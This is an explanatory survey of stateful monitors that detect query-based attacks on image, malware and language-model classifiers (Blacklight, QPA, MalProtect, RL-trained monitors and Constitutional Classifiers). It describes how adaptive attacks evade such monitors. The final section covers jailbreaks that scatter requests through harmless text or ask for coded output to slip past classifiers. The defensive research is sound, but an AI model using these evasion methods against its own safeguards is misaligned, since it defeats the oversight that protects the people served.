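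For each new query, the monitor finds the 50 most similar stored queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that 0.1% of the classifier's training pictures would trigger an alarm if someone sent them in random order. After an alarm, the service bans the account and clears its stored queries.

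This design limits how often the monitor can raise an alarm. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten queries and three neighbours instead of 50. The first query the monitor can judge is the fourth. If it raises an alarm, it clears the store and can't judge another query until the eighth, so ten queries can trigger at most two alarms. Zheng and colleagues used the monitor against a different attack, in which someone repurposes a classifier for their own task, and found that the monitor worked well there too.

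With 50 neighbours, the monitor can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. One attack that estimates the target's gradient used an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms. Another, the Boundary Attack, used 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both alarm counts are almost exactly the maximum possible, so the monitor raised an alarm at nearly every opportunity.

Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the attacker could continue from a new account after each ban, but the monitor forced the attacker to use hundreds or thousands of accounts per success. The most effective adapted attack, which disguised its queries, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered an average of 97 alarms. It triggered only 12 when the monitor compared raw pixels, so using the encoder increased the number of alarms about eightfold.

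### Blacklight

Bans are a weak deterrent if attackers can get accounts cheaply. Blacklight instead compares each new query with recent queries from all users, regardless of account, and refuses it if it looks suspicious.

Blacklight gives each picture a fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it first sorts the 3,072 pixel values into bins 50 units wide, on a scale from 0 to 255, which removes most small changes. It then hashes each of the 3,053 runs of 20 consecutive values. A hash function turns its input into a random-looking number that nobody can feasibly reverse. Blacklight adds a secret value, or *salt*, so attackers cannot compute the hashes themselves. The fingerprint consists of the top 50 hashes in numerical order. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any stored query, Blacklight refuses the new one.

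Domico and colleagues' attack, for example, shifts five values at each step by at most 0.05 each, or about 13 units on this scale. Most of these shifts would leave the value in the same bin. Even if all five values changed bins, they would affect at most 100 of the 3,053 runs, so about 48 of the 50 hashes should still match.

Li, Shan and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the chance that Blacklight flags a pair of pictures. If each picture has N hashes before the selection and D of them differ between the two, then

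$$P(\text{flag})\;\le\;\sum_{k=26}^{50}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}$$

This is the chance of drawing more than 25 shared hashes in 50 draws. With N at 3,053, it is about 0.1% for two pictures that share 30% of their hashes and 99.8% for two that share 70%. Blacklight's actual behaviour on CIFAR-10 was close to the limit.

In tests of five attacks on four image tasks, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false alarm rate stayed below 0.1%.

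In the same tests on CIFAR-10, the older monitor by Chen, Carlini and Wagner flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded. The detection rate is low because this monitor cannot flag more than one query in 51. Its designers relied on the cost of new accounts, which this comparison left out.

Li, Shan and colleagues chose refusal over bans and misdirection. A ban does more harm to an honest user when the monitor is wrong, and an attacker can get round it with another account. Misdirection takes more computation, and the service has to avoid accidentally giving the attacker a valid answer.

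Blacklight needs earlier queries to compare with new ones. In tests that simulated much more efficient attacks by keeping only ten queries from each, Blacklight detected 31% to 100% of them, depending on the attack method.

### Detection and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms about honest users. Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary Attacks when they were allowed to make changes four times as large as usual. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised this to 95%, but false alarms rose to 0.74%.

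Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. In the simplest version of their model, each query is a single number and honest queries cluster around different whole numbers. The monitor rounds every query and flags it if an earlier one rounded to the same number. The attacker takes an honest query and adds random noise with standard deviation β. If $\alpha_{fp}$ is the false-alarm rate, the detection rate $\alpha_{det}$ satisfies

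$$\alpha_{det}\;\le\;1-2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)\right](1-\alpha_{fp})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no false alarms, the monitor can detect at most 95% of attack queries when β is 0.25, and at most 68% when β is 0.5. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the second figure only to 71%.

For pictures and more general representations, the limit becomes

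$$\alpha_{det}\;\le\;P\!\left(\lVert\delta\rVert\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right)$$

Here δ is the attacker's noise and M is the average distance between two honest queries. $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the representation can stretch a distance. The formula confirms that noisier attacks are harder to catch at a given false-alarm rate. But the limit is well below 100% only when the noise is roughly as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures, so the formula is of little use for ordinary attacks.

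Hooda and colleagues' measurements are more useful in practice. They tested Blacklight and PIHA, a similar monitor with a different image fingerprint, on collections of up to a million pictures. Detecting more attacks always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker added noise.

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million queries a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its monitor detects 99% of the hostile queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. Each day it will raise 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct. Refusing flagged queries would inconvenience some honest users each day, but banning the accounts that sent them might lock out up to 1,000. At Blacklight's stricter setting, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.74%,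 the monitor would raise about 7,400 false alarms a day.

False alarms also tend to affect particular users. Someone who submits frames from a fixed camera sends nearly identical pictures all day and could trigger repeated alarms. Because Blacklight compares queries from all users, two people who upload the same popular picture would produce a perfect match.

### A refusal is also feedback

The sender can infer from a refusal that the monitor flagged the query as too similar to an earlier one, and from an ordinary answer that it did not. An attacker can therefore treat the monitor as a second target and learn from its decisions, much as a decision-based attack learns from a classifier's labels. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this information to raise attack success against four monitors,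 including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Blacklight's designers tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. The best-informed attacker knew every setting except the salt, but used up its distortion budget after at most 533 queries. None of these attackers used refusals to tune their queries, so in the terms of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, the attacks were adapted but not self-adaptive. Blacklight's perfect score was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared.

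A monitor that refuses queries can reveal up to one bit with every query, and the attacker keeps the account. A ban reveals information more slowly. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculated that an attacker who watches when a ban arrives can learn about 5.6 bits from each account. The service can reduce this by delaying the ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two. If no account can send more than about a million queries, a ban can then arrive at only 21 possible query counts, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. But the delay gives attackers extra queries before each ban, so they might need only half as many accounts.

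### Judging the whole history

An attacker can learn to keep each query just far enough from the others to pass a threshold, but the queries must still be related for the attack to make progress. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor, QPA, that checks the whole series of queries instead of the closest pair.

QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a minimum. An attack builds a large connected graph, while honest queries mostly remain alone or in small groups. QPA scores each graph by adding up the similarities on its links. Suppose an attack creates 300 links with a similarity of 0.3 each, and two honest users happen to send pictures with a similarity of 0.9. A monitor that flags any pair above 0.5 would miss the attack and stop an honest user. Under QPA, the attack scores 90 and the honest pair scores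 0.9.

The monitor then checks whether the highest score is an outlier by computing

$$G=\frac{Y_{\max}-\bar Y}{s}$$

where $Y_{\max}$ is the highest score, and $\bar Y$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. If G exceeds a critical value, QPA sets that graph aside as suspicious and repeats the test on the rest. A neural network trained on the shapes of attack graphs and honest graphs makes the final decision, once a graph has more than 15 queries. This second check matters, because without it the false-alarm rate in one set of tests rose from zero to 5.29%.

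Li, Zhang and colleagues compared QPA with Blacklight and PIHA, using six attacks and up to four image datasets. The last row of the table gives the success rate of attacks that adapted to the monitor's decisions.

| Average result | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries detected | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Queries before detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms, mixed pictures | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
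| False alarms, video frames | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |
| Success of self-adaptive attacks | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

The averages for mixed pictures make QPA look better on false alarms than it usually was, because Blacklight's rate reached 13% in one test but was 0.14% or less in all the others. On CIFAR-10, QPA raised about twice as many false alarms as Blacklight. QPA's advantage on video frames is much larger, and it matters for any service whose honest users send similar pictures.

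Self-adaptive attacks did best against QPA on CIFAR-10, where 20% succeeded. Some finished within ten queries, before QPA had a large enough graph to judge. The 4.08% average success rate also comes from attacks whose basic method predates QPA. They could adjust their settings in response to QPA, but nobody had redesigned them to evade its graph-based detection.

In the earlier example with 100 hostile queries in a million, QPA's average rates would give 96 true alarms and about 400 false ones. Roughly one alarm in five would be correct, compared with one in 11 before.

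#### Watching the target's confidence

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a successor that also uses the target's answers. The detector first groups similar queries, using secret random rounding to make the comparison harder for an attacker to predict. It then checks whether the target's confidence changes systematically from one query to the next. In the invented frog episode, confidence fell overall, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.84, 0.86, 0.63 and 0.42. Pictures from a fixed camera should produce small fluctuations with no trend.

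The check is a standard statistical one, the Ljung–Box test:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

Here n is the number of queries in the group, h is the longest gap considered, and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between each confidence value and the one k queries earlier. The monitor raises an alarm if a group has at least 15 queries and the probability of a Q this large arising by chance is below 2.5%.

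Lee and colleagues tested streams in which 2,000 of the 7,000 harmless pictures were camera stills. Their monitor detected essentially all the attack queries. It wrongly flagged none of the harmless queries on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, while Blacklight wrongly flagged 31% and 42%. When Lee and colleagues retuned Blacklight to remove its false alarms, it detected only 67% and 54% of attack queries. The second check improves the trade-off considerably, but a 6% false alarm rate would still be far too high for a busy service that receives many similar pictures.

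The evidence that this monitor resists self-adaptive attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues tried two such attacks, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries, even when the monitor used only its similarity check. But both also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Li, Zhang and colleagues had recorded success rates of 82% and 98% for attacks of the same kind, so Lee and colleagues' versions may have been less effective.

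### Malware needs different signals

Similarity between queries is a less reliable sign of an attack when the queries are computer programs. A malware classifier typically receives a list of features, such as the system functions a program calls, each marked present or absent. Two versions of the same malicious program can have very different lists and still do the same thing. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that monitors from other fields performed poorly on malware. Monitors of language models have a similar problem, since two prompts can make the same request in different words.

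MalProtect calculates six scores for each query. One measures how close it is to the nearest recent query:

$$S_1=\frac{\bar d-d_{\min}}{\bar d}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the number of features that differ between the two and $\bar d$ is the average difference between programs in the training data. If programs normally differ in 40 features and the new query differs from a recent one in only two, the score is 0.95. Another score measures how many features the query shares with a recent one. This helps because malware has to keep certain features in order to work, however much the attacker changes the rest.

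Two more scores show whether the program has unusually many features, one compared with the training data and the other with recent queries. The last two make the same comparisons for the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This error is usually larger for programs unlike those the network trained on.

MalProtect examines the last 10,000 queries from all users. A small decision model, trained on more than 1,000 simulated examples, combines the scores from several signals. An analyst can then see which signals led to an alarm, which is harder with a single neural network. When MalProtect suspects an attack, it answers "malware", so the attacker sees what looks like an ordinary failed attempt instead of a refusal. But a false alarm labels an honest developer's program as malware.

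In tests on Android and Windows programs, query attacks evaded the classifier over 80% less often when MalProtect was in use. Rashid and Such also tested MalProtect against an attacker with complete knowledge of it and report that the attacker could not achieve significant evasion.

### Storage, many accounts and slow attacks

Storing past queries is fairly cheap. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's defence stores each query as 256 numbers, which take up 512 bytes. At the limit Google then set for its image service, one user could send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours, and storing all of them would take 5.5 GB and cost about $0.14 a month. Blacklight stores a 1,600-byte fingerprint for each query, so a million queries take 1.6 GB.

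Searching the store can be harder. Comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes on a server, while Blacklight could check 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds. QPA keeps only the 20 most suspicious graphs in memory and moves the rest to disk. Lee and colleagues' monitor used at most about 25 MB, partly because it discards older queries.

Monitors that compare queries across all users remove most of the advantage of having many accounts. They can also detect several attacks at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran four different attacks together and mixed the attack queries with 99 times as many legitimate ones. QPA detected 97% of the attack queries when all four attacks started from the same picture and 94% when they started from different ones.

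Slow attacks are harder to rule out because every monitor eventually discards its records of past queries. Blacklight and QPA clear theirs once a day, so an attacker can stop when detected and resume the next day. Against Blacklight, the fastest attack in Li, Shan and colleagues' tests would need 1,092 days to succeed this way. If a busier service had to clear its records every hour, the same attack would take about 45 days. QPA needs more queries to detect an attack, so it allows about 20 a day, and an attack of average length (6,721 queries) would take 333 days. MalProtect keeps only the 10,000 most recent queries, which would cover about 14 minutes on a service that receives a million a day.

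The estimates for Blacklight and QPA assume an attacker who has not learned to avoid detection. An attacker who triggers fewer alarms can send more queries each day and finish sooner.

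## What happens when the attacker and the monitor both adapt?

An attacker can learn to evade a fixed-threshold monitor such as Blacklight, but a monitor could respond by changing its settings. In the 2025 version of their paper, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune attacks and a monitor against each other, first in turn and then at the same time.

### The rules of the game

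The team used two decision-based attacks, which start with a picture of a ship and gradually change it towards a picture of a truck while keeping the label "ship". BAGS takes partly random steps along the boundary between the two labels, then steps towards the truck picture. HopSkipJump (HSJA) finds a point on the boundary, sends a batch of slightly different queries to estimate which way the boundary faces, jumps in the most promising direction and repeats.

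The standard versions of both attacks use hand-chosen settings. The self-adaptive versions add a policy, trained with PPO, that adjusts these settings during the attack. It controls four settings for BAGS, including the step sizes, and three for HSJA, including the number of queries in a burst. Its input is only a summary of progress, such as the remaining distance and the number of queries used, so its training can carry over to new pictures.

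Like Blacklight, the monitor ignores accounts. Like Chen, Carlini and Wagner's monitor, it uses an encoder, which gives each picture x a position $\mathcal L(x)$ close to those of similar pictures. For each query $x_t$, the monitor's policy chooses a radius $\sigma_t$ between 0 and 1, and the service returns

$$\begin{cases}\text{the second most likely class} & \text{if } \lVert\mathcal L(x_t)-\mathcal L(k)\rVert_2<\sigma_t\\ \text{the most likely class} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

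where k is the last query that the monitor judged to be part of an attack. A query that falls inside the region becomes the new k, so the region follows the attack as it moves. The attacker never receives a refusal, only a label that may be false.

The monitor's reward has to balance stopping attacks against answering honest users correctly. In one version the team tried, an attack query at distance z from k earns the monitor σ − z. An honest query earns 1 − σ if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Suppose a query lies almost on top of k, and the monitor thinks it is part of an attack with probability P. Setting σ to 1 gives a false answer and an expected reward of P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1. Setting σ to 0 gives a true answer and an expected reward of 1 − P. If only the current query matters, the false answer is better when

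$$2P-1>1-P,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

In training, each query had a 50% chance of coming from the attacker. The other queries were benign images with random noise added, so the monitor could not identify an attack by noise alone.

The monitor also needed information it could learn from. Even with full knowledge of how the HSJA attack works, the team could not hand-design measurements that let the monitor learn to stop it. They succeeded by training another network on the differences between the latest query and the 25 most recent suspected queries.

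### Why a monitor might need to adapt

HSJA's designers proved that if a model always returns its most likely class, the attack converges to a point where no small change can bring the picture closer to the original and keep the false label. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' first proposition is that a service can keep HSJA beyond a chosen distance only if it sometimes returns an answer other than the most likely class. The service also needs a memory, because an honest user might send exactly the same picture as an attacker, and without a memory the service would have to treat both alike.

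This proposition assumes that the model stays fixed, that the attacker has enough queries, and that the attack converges to a point within the chosen distance. HSJA's convergence proof does not establish the last assumption, because a robust enough model might not misclassify any picture that close to the original. That assumption fitted the results on CIFAR-10, where both self-adaptive attacks always succeeded against a model hardened by training on attacks but without a monitor. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they succeeded against a hardened model only 51% and 34% of the time within 5,000 queries. Truthful answers therefore make a search possible but don't guarantee that it will succeed in a reasonable time.

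The second proposition says that an attack with fixed settings does worse when a monitor interferes. HSJA estimates the best direction by computing

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_b\,u_b$$

where each $u_b$ is a random direction. The value $\phi_b$ is +1 if a small step in that direction keeps the label "ship", and −1 if it does not. With truthful answers, the average points towards the side of the boundary where the label is "ship". If the monitor catches every query and makes each one look like a failure, the average contains no information about the boundary and shrinks towards zero as B grows. The proof for HSJA covers only this limit of complete detection. The proof for BAGS assumes that the monitor catches at least some queries.

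According to the third proposition, an attacker can learn to evade a fixed monitor without seeing inside it. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for each query that the monitor does not flag, and improves its policy by gradient ascent. This assumes that the attacker knows which queries were flagged and that gradient ascent finds the best policy. Misdirection weakens the first assumption, because the attacker can mistake a false label for a true one. The reward is also incomplete, since an attacker could maximise it by sending unrelated photographs. In the experiments, the team mainly rewarded attackers for reducing the distance to the original picture.

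A corollary applies the same reasoning to the monitor, which finds its best policy by training against the best evasive attacker, held fixed. The reward in the corollary counts only flagged attack queries, so a monitor that flagged everything would score perfectly. The experiments avoided this by penalising false answers to honest users.

### Results on small photographs

All results below come from the same 100 CIFAR-10 test episodes, with a normally trained model and up to 5,000 queries per episode. An attack succeeded if it made the model give the chosen wrong label to an image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 from the original.

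| Attack | Monitor | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 5% | 100% |
| Self-adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Self-adaptive | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Fixed | Trained | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained against the trained monitor | Trained, then fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then fixed | Retrained in reply | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning (attacker's best result) | 5% | 23% |
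| Learning | Learning (monitor's best result) | 0% | 1% |

The fixed monitor seemed very effective until the attacks could adapt to it. BAGS's success rate rose from 5% to 100% even without a monitor, so part of the attacks' improvement came from better tuning in general. HSJA already succeeded every time without a monitor, so its rise from 7% to 85% with one is clearer evidence that an attack can learn to evade a monitor.

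Training the monitor made it much harder to beat. Tuning alone no longer worked, so from the retrained attack onwards the team also let attackers rotate, crop or otherwise transform pictures before sending them. The fall from 93% to 30% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the attacker did worse despite having more tools. These transformations also interfere with the search, which helps explain why HSJA reached only 2%.

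The starting picture was at an average distance of about 20 from the original. Retrained BAGS reduced that average to 6.3 after 1,000 queries and 4.5 after 5,000, so a larger budget would probably have raised its success rate above 30%. Once the monitor had retrained, BAGS made almost no progress, and the average was still 19 after 5,000 queries. The success threshold of 3 is also generous, ten times the limit Domico and colleagues allowed on the same kind of picture.

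Training a monitor against an old attack can make the monitor weaker against a new one. On MNIST, self-adaptive BAGS beat the fixed monitor 29% of the time, but after the attack was retrained, it beat the trained monitor 39% of the time. HSJA's success rate, by contrast, fell from 61% to 36%. Retraining the monitor again brought both rates down to zero.

When both sides learned at once on CIFAR-10, HSJA's success rate ranged from 1% to 23%, depending on the rewards and training settings. Its best result was well above the 2% it achieved against a fixed monitor, even though a fixed monitor should be easier to learn to beat. Either the monitor learned less well when the attack kept changing, or the 2% is low partly because the attack had not trained well.

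### What honest users lose

In tests where about half of all queries were attacks, the classifier labelled 91.69% of honest pictures correctly without a monitor, and between 91.37% and 91.69% with one. When all queries were honest, accuracy with the trained monitors fell to between 90.48% and 90.95%.

That is a loss of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. A service with a million honest queries a day would give roughly 7,400 to 12,100 extra wrong answers each day. The users who receive them would have no warning, whereas users who are refused an answer at least know that something has gone wrong.

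The monitor probably gives too many false answers because half the queries in its training were hostile. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest retraining it for the actual rate of attacks, but an operator would have to estimate that rate and keep the estimate up to date. They also used separate photographs as honest queries, so the results don't show how the monitor would treat an honest user who sends nearly identical frames from a camera.

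The team assumed in its experiments that only one attack happens at a time. This matters because the region has a single centre, which two attacks on different pictures could keep pulling back and forth. The team says its way of storing queries could extend to simultaneous attacks but did not test this. It also tested the defence only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, whose pictures are tiny. Speed is less of a problem, at least for pictures this small, because the defence took about 8 milliseconds to answer a query on an ordinary processor.

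### The comparison with Blacklight

The team also tested Blacklight against OARS, which Feng and colleagues had used to adapt existing attacks so they learn from Blacklight's refusals. The results below are for the normally trained CIFAR-10 model.

| Attack | Monitor | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Self-adaptive | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
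| OARS | Trained against the team's own attack | 0% | 50% |
| OARS | Retrained against OARS | 0% | 5% |

The self-adaptive attacks beat Blacklight most of the time, even though it sent them no refusals. OARS did much worse than in Feng and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it relies on a refusal signal that this experiment replaced with an ordinary label. The comparison therefore tests attacks under misdirection fairly, but it gives only weak evidence of how OARS performs against Blacklight's original design.

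The last two rows qualify the paper's claim that the trained monitor outperforms Blacklight. The monitor that had cut the success rate of the team's own attacks to zero let the HSJA version of OARS succeed half the time, the same rate as with Blacklight. Retraining the monitor against OARS cut this to 5%. Clean accuracy was slightly lower with the trained monitors (91.59% to 91.69%) than with Blacklight (91.71%).

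### Best responses and cycles

A *best response* is the policy that does best against a particular opponent. In *iterated best response*, each side in turn learns a best response to the other's latest policy. *InnateCoder* (2025) describes this as perhaps the simplest way for two players to train against each other. The process can go on forever. The numbers in this invented example are attack success rates.

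| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 10% | 70% |
| Monitor B | 60% | 20% |

If the defender uses monitor A, the attacker learns attack 2 and succeeds 70% of the time. The defender switches to B, which cuts the success rate to 20%. The attacker returns to attack 1 and succeeds 60% of the time, so the defender returns to A. Each change helps the side that makes it, but after four changes both sides are back where they started. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces this failure to the assumption that a policy which beats the latest opponent also beats the earlier ones. The assumption is false in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

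Learning more gradually does not necessarily solve the problem. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied two players who use a common family of learning methods in an idealised game where one side's gain is the other's loss. They proved that play almost always keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point.

The defender in the example can do better by choosing randomly, using monitor A 40% of the time and monitor B 60%. Attack 1 then succeeds 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40% of the time, and attack 2 succeeds 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% of the time. Even an attacker who knows these probabilities gains nothing by switching attacks. This weakens the argument that a monitor has to keep adapting, because a fixed policy with the right randomness can be safe from further learning. In practice, the attacker sends thousands of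 queries and might work out which monitor is running, so the defender would also have to plan for that.

*Exploitability* is the usual measure of how far a policy falls short. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) define it in *Approximate Exploitability* by the policy's performance against its worst-case opponent. Finding that opponent exactly is impractical in large games, so they train one instead. So a low success rate, such as HSJA's 2%, may reflect the trained opponent's limits, as it did with the first Shade attacker.

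Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that success rates oscillated as the two sides took turns and eventually levelled off, which they interpret as an equilibrium for each dataset and attack. But their sequence is short, with only two rounds of training for each side before both learned at once. They acknowledge that standard convergence guarantees do not apply when both sides learn independently. Testing the monitor retrained against OARS on the earlier attacks would be one way to look for a cycle, but they don't report such a test.

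Training against a collection of past opponents is more reliable. In *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), each side keeps all its earlier policies. The method measures how every attacker does against every defender, calculates the best random mixture of policies for each side, and trains a new policy for each side against the opponent's mixture. It stops when neither new policy improves on the existing mixture. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) explains PSRO in detail. For large networks, *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes a closely related method in which each new policy is only an approximate best response.

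Measuring every pairing of ten attackers and ten monitors means testing 100 pairs. Testing each pair as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did, with 100 episodes of up to 5,000 queries, could take 50 million attack queries. Lanier and colleagues reduce the work by simulating the pairings most likely to affect the answer and predicting the rest. In simpler games, training can converge. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) models a network intrusion as a contest over when to act, and finds that the exploitability of the learned strategies converges when each side trains against the other's past play.

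### Network defenders and new attacker actions

So far both sides have adjusted a known set of controls. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (October 2026), Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos studied what happens when the attacker gains new ones. They used CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network of 13 machines. The attacker starts on one user's computer and tries to reach and disrupt an important server. The defender can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious files, or restore a machine to a safe state.

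The team gave the attacker two new actions. One floods a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender. The other is a stealthy break-in that the defender detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary version. Nobody knew how best to use these actions, so the team trained attackers to find out.

The simulator's own reward gave an attacker little sign of whether it was getting closer to the server. The team therefore designed a tree of stages, such as flooding at least three machines, breaking into the company's servers and reaching the target, and rewarded the attacker for progress through them. They measured success as the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server. The two standard attackers, BLine and Meander, never succeeded against either defender tested.

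One of those defenders, CardiffUni, had won the original competition. An attacker trained with the simulator's reward and no new actions disrupted the server in 3% of tests against CardiffUni, but one trained with the staged reward did so in 66%. This shows that CardiffUni was already vulnerable and that earlier tests had used attackers too weak to show this.

The other defender, KEEP, did resist the learned attacker until the attacker gained new actions. The team then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, BLine and Meander.

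| New actions available | Attacker success before KEEP retrained | Attacker success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthy break-in | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 63% | 0% |

Retraining made KEEP slightly worse against the old attackers. Its average score against BLine fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9 (zero is best), although BLine still never disrupted the server. This loss is small compared with KEEP's improvement from −894 to −40 against the learned attacker when both new actions were available.

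The team did not train a new attacker against the retrained KEEP, so the near-zero attack success rates correspond to the point in the image experiments where the monitor had just retrained. On CIFAR-10, the first trained monitor also reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, but BAGS then succeeded 30% of the time after retraining. KEEP might hold up better against a retrained attacker, but this experiment did not test that.

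Other work on network defence suggests that defenders can do badly against unfamiliar attackers. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained a defender against BLine in a simplified version of the same challenge. It scored −19.0 against BLine but −104.1 against Meander, which it had not trained against. A defender trained on both scored −40.2 against BLine and −79.2 against Meander. This avoids the worst result, but a defender trained on only one of the attackers does better against that attacker. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used CAGE 4, a later challenge in the same series, and trained a language model to plan attacks, rewarding it for the damage the attacks did. The model worsened the scores of four fixed defenders by an average of 628%.

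Learning may not fully explain that figure. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) hand-wrote an attacker that concentrated on doing damage. Against it, KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points, an increase of nearly 500%. Two runs of an identical defender also differed by up to 14.9 points on the same test networks. The large effects are therefore credible, but small differences between CAGE 4 defenders may be noise.

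A defender can train against new actions only after someone has identified them and added them to the simulator. Potteiger and colleagues did this, and designed the reward tree, by hand. Malware detection has the same problem. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) retrained a detector on learned attacks and cut the attack success rate to below 17%. But the protection weakened as the attacker gained ways of modifying programs that the defender had not included in training.

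## Can monitors stop repeated attempts on language models and agents?

An attacker who wants an image misclassified has to stay within a distortion budget, so the queries resemble one another. An attacker using text has no such limit and can phrase the same forbidden request as a technical question, a scene from a play or a piece of unfinished code. These prompts may have hardly a word in common, so a monitor such as Blacklight, which counts matching fragments, would find no matches.

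A monitor that compares the meanings of requests instead of their words catches careless attackers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests the system has already refused, and for abrupt changes of intent within a session, such as a move from general questions to running code. But honest users produce both signals. They often reword a harmless question after a refusal, and a programmer may ask how a function works and then run it.

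### What a monitor can watch

Monitors of language models differ mainly in how much they consider at once.

| What the monitor judges | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One message | A request that is plainly harmful | A request whose parts each look harmless |
| One conversation | Gradual escalation, and coded replies that make sense only beside the question | An attacker who opens a new conversation for each attempt |
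| One account's history | Repeated attempts, and tasks split over many conversations | An attacker with several accounts |
| Traffic across accounts | Attacks that several accounts share | Attacks too small to stand out in everyone's traffic |

A wider view also requires more stored data and gives honest users more chances to look suspicious.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence with two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output as it appears. Both are trained on synthetic data generated using a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so the developer can cover a new threat by changing the list.

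In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material. They could also get the model to answer in a code that a classifier couldn't interpret from the output alone. Such tricks made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between those two figures suggests that a better trick might reduce accuracy less.

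The team's remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which judges each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This made the defence about 50% more expensive, so they put a cheaper check in front. In the final version, that check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the protected model computes anyway. It runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

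$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Paid red-teamers looked for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
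|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

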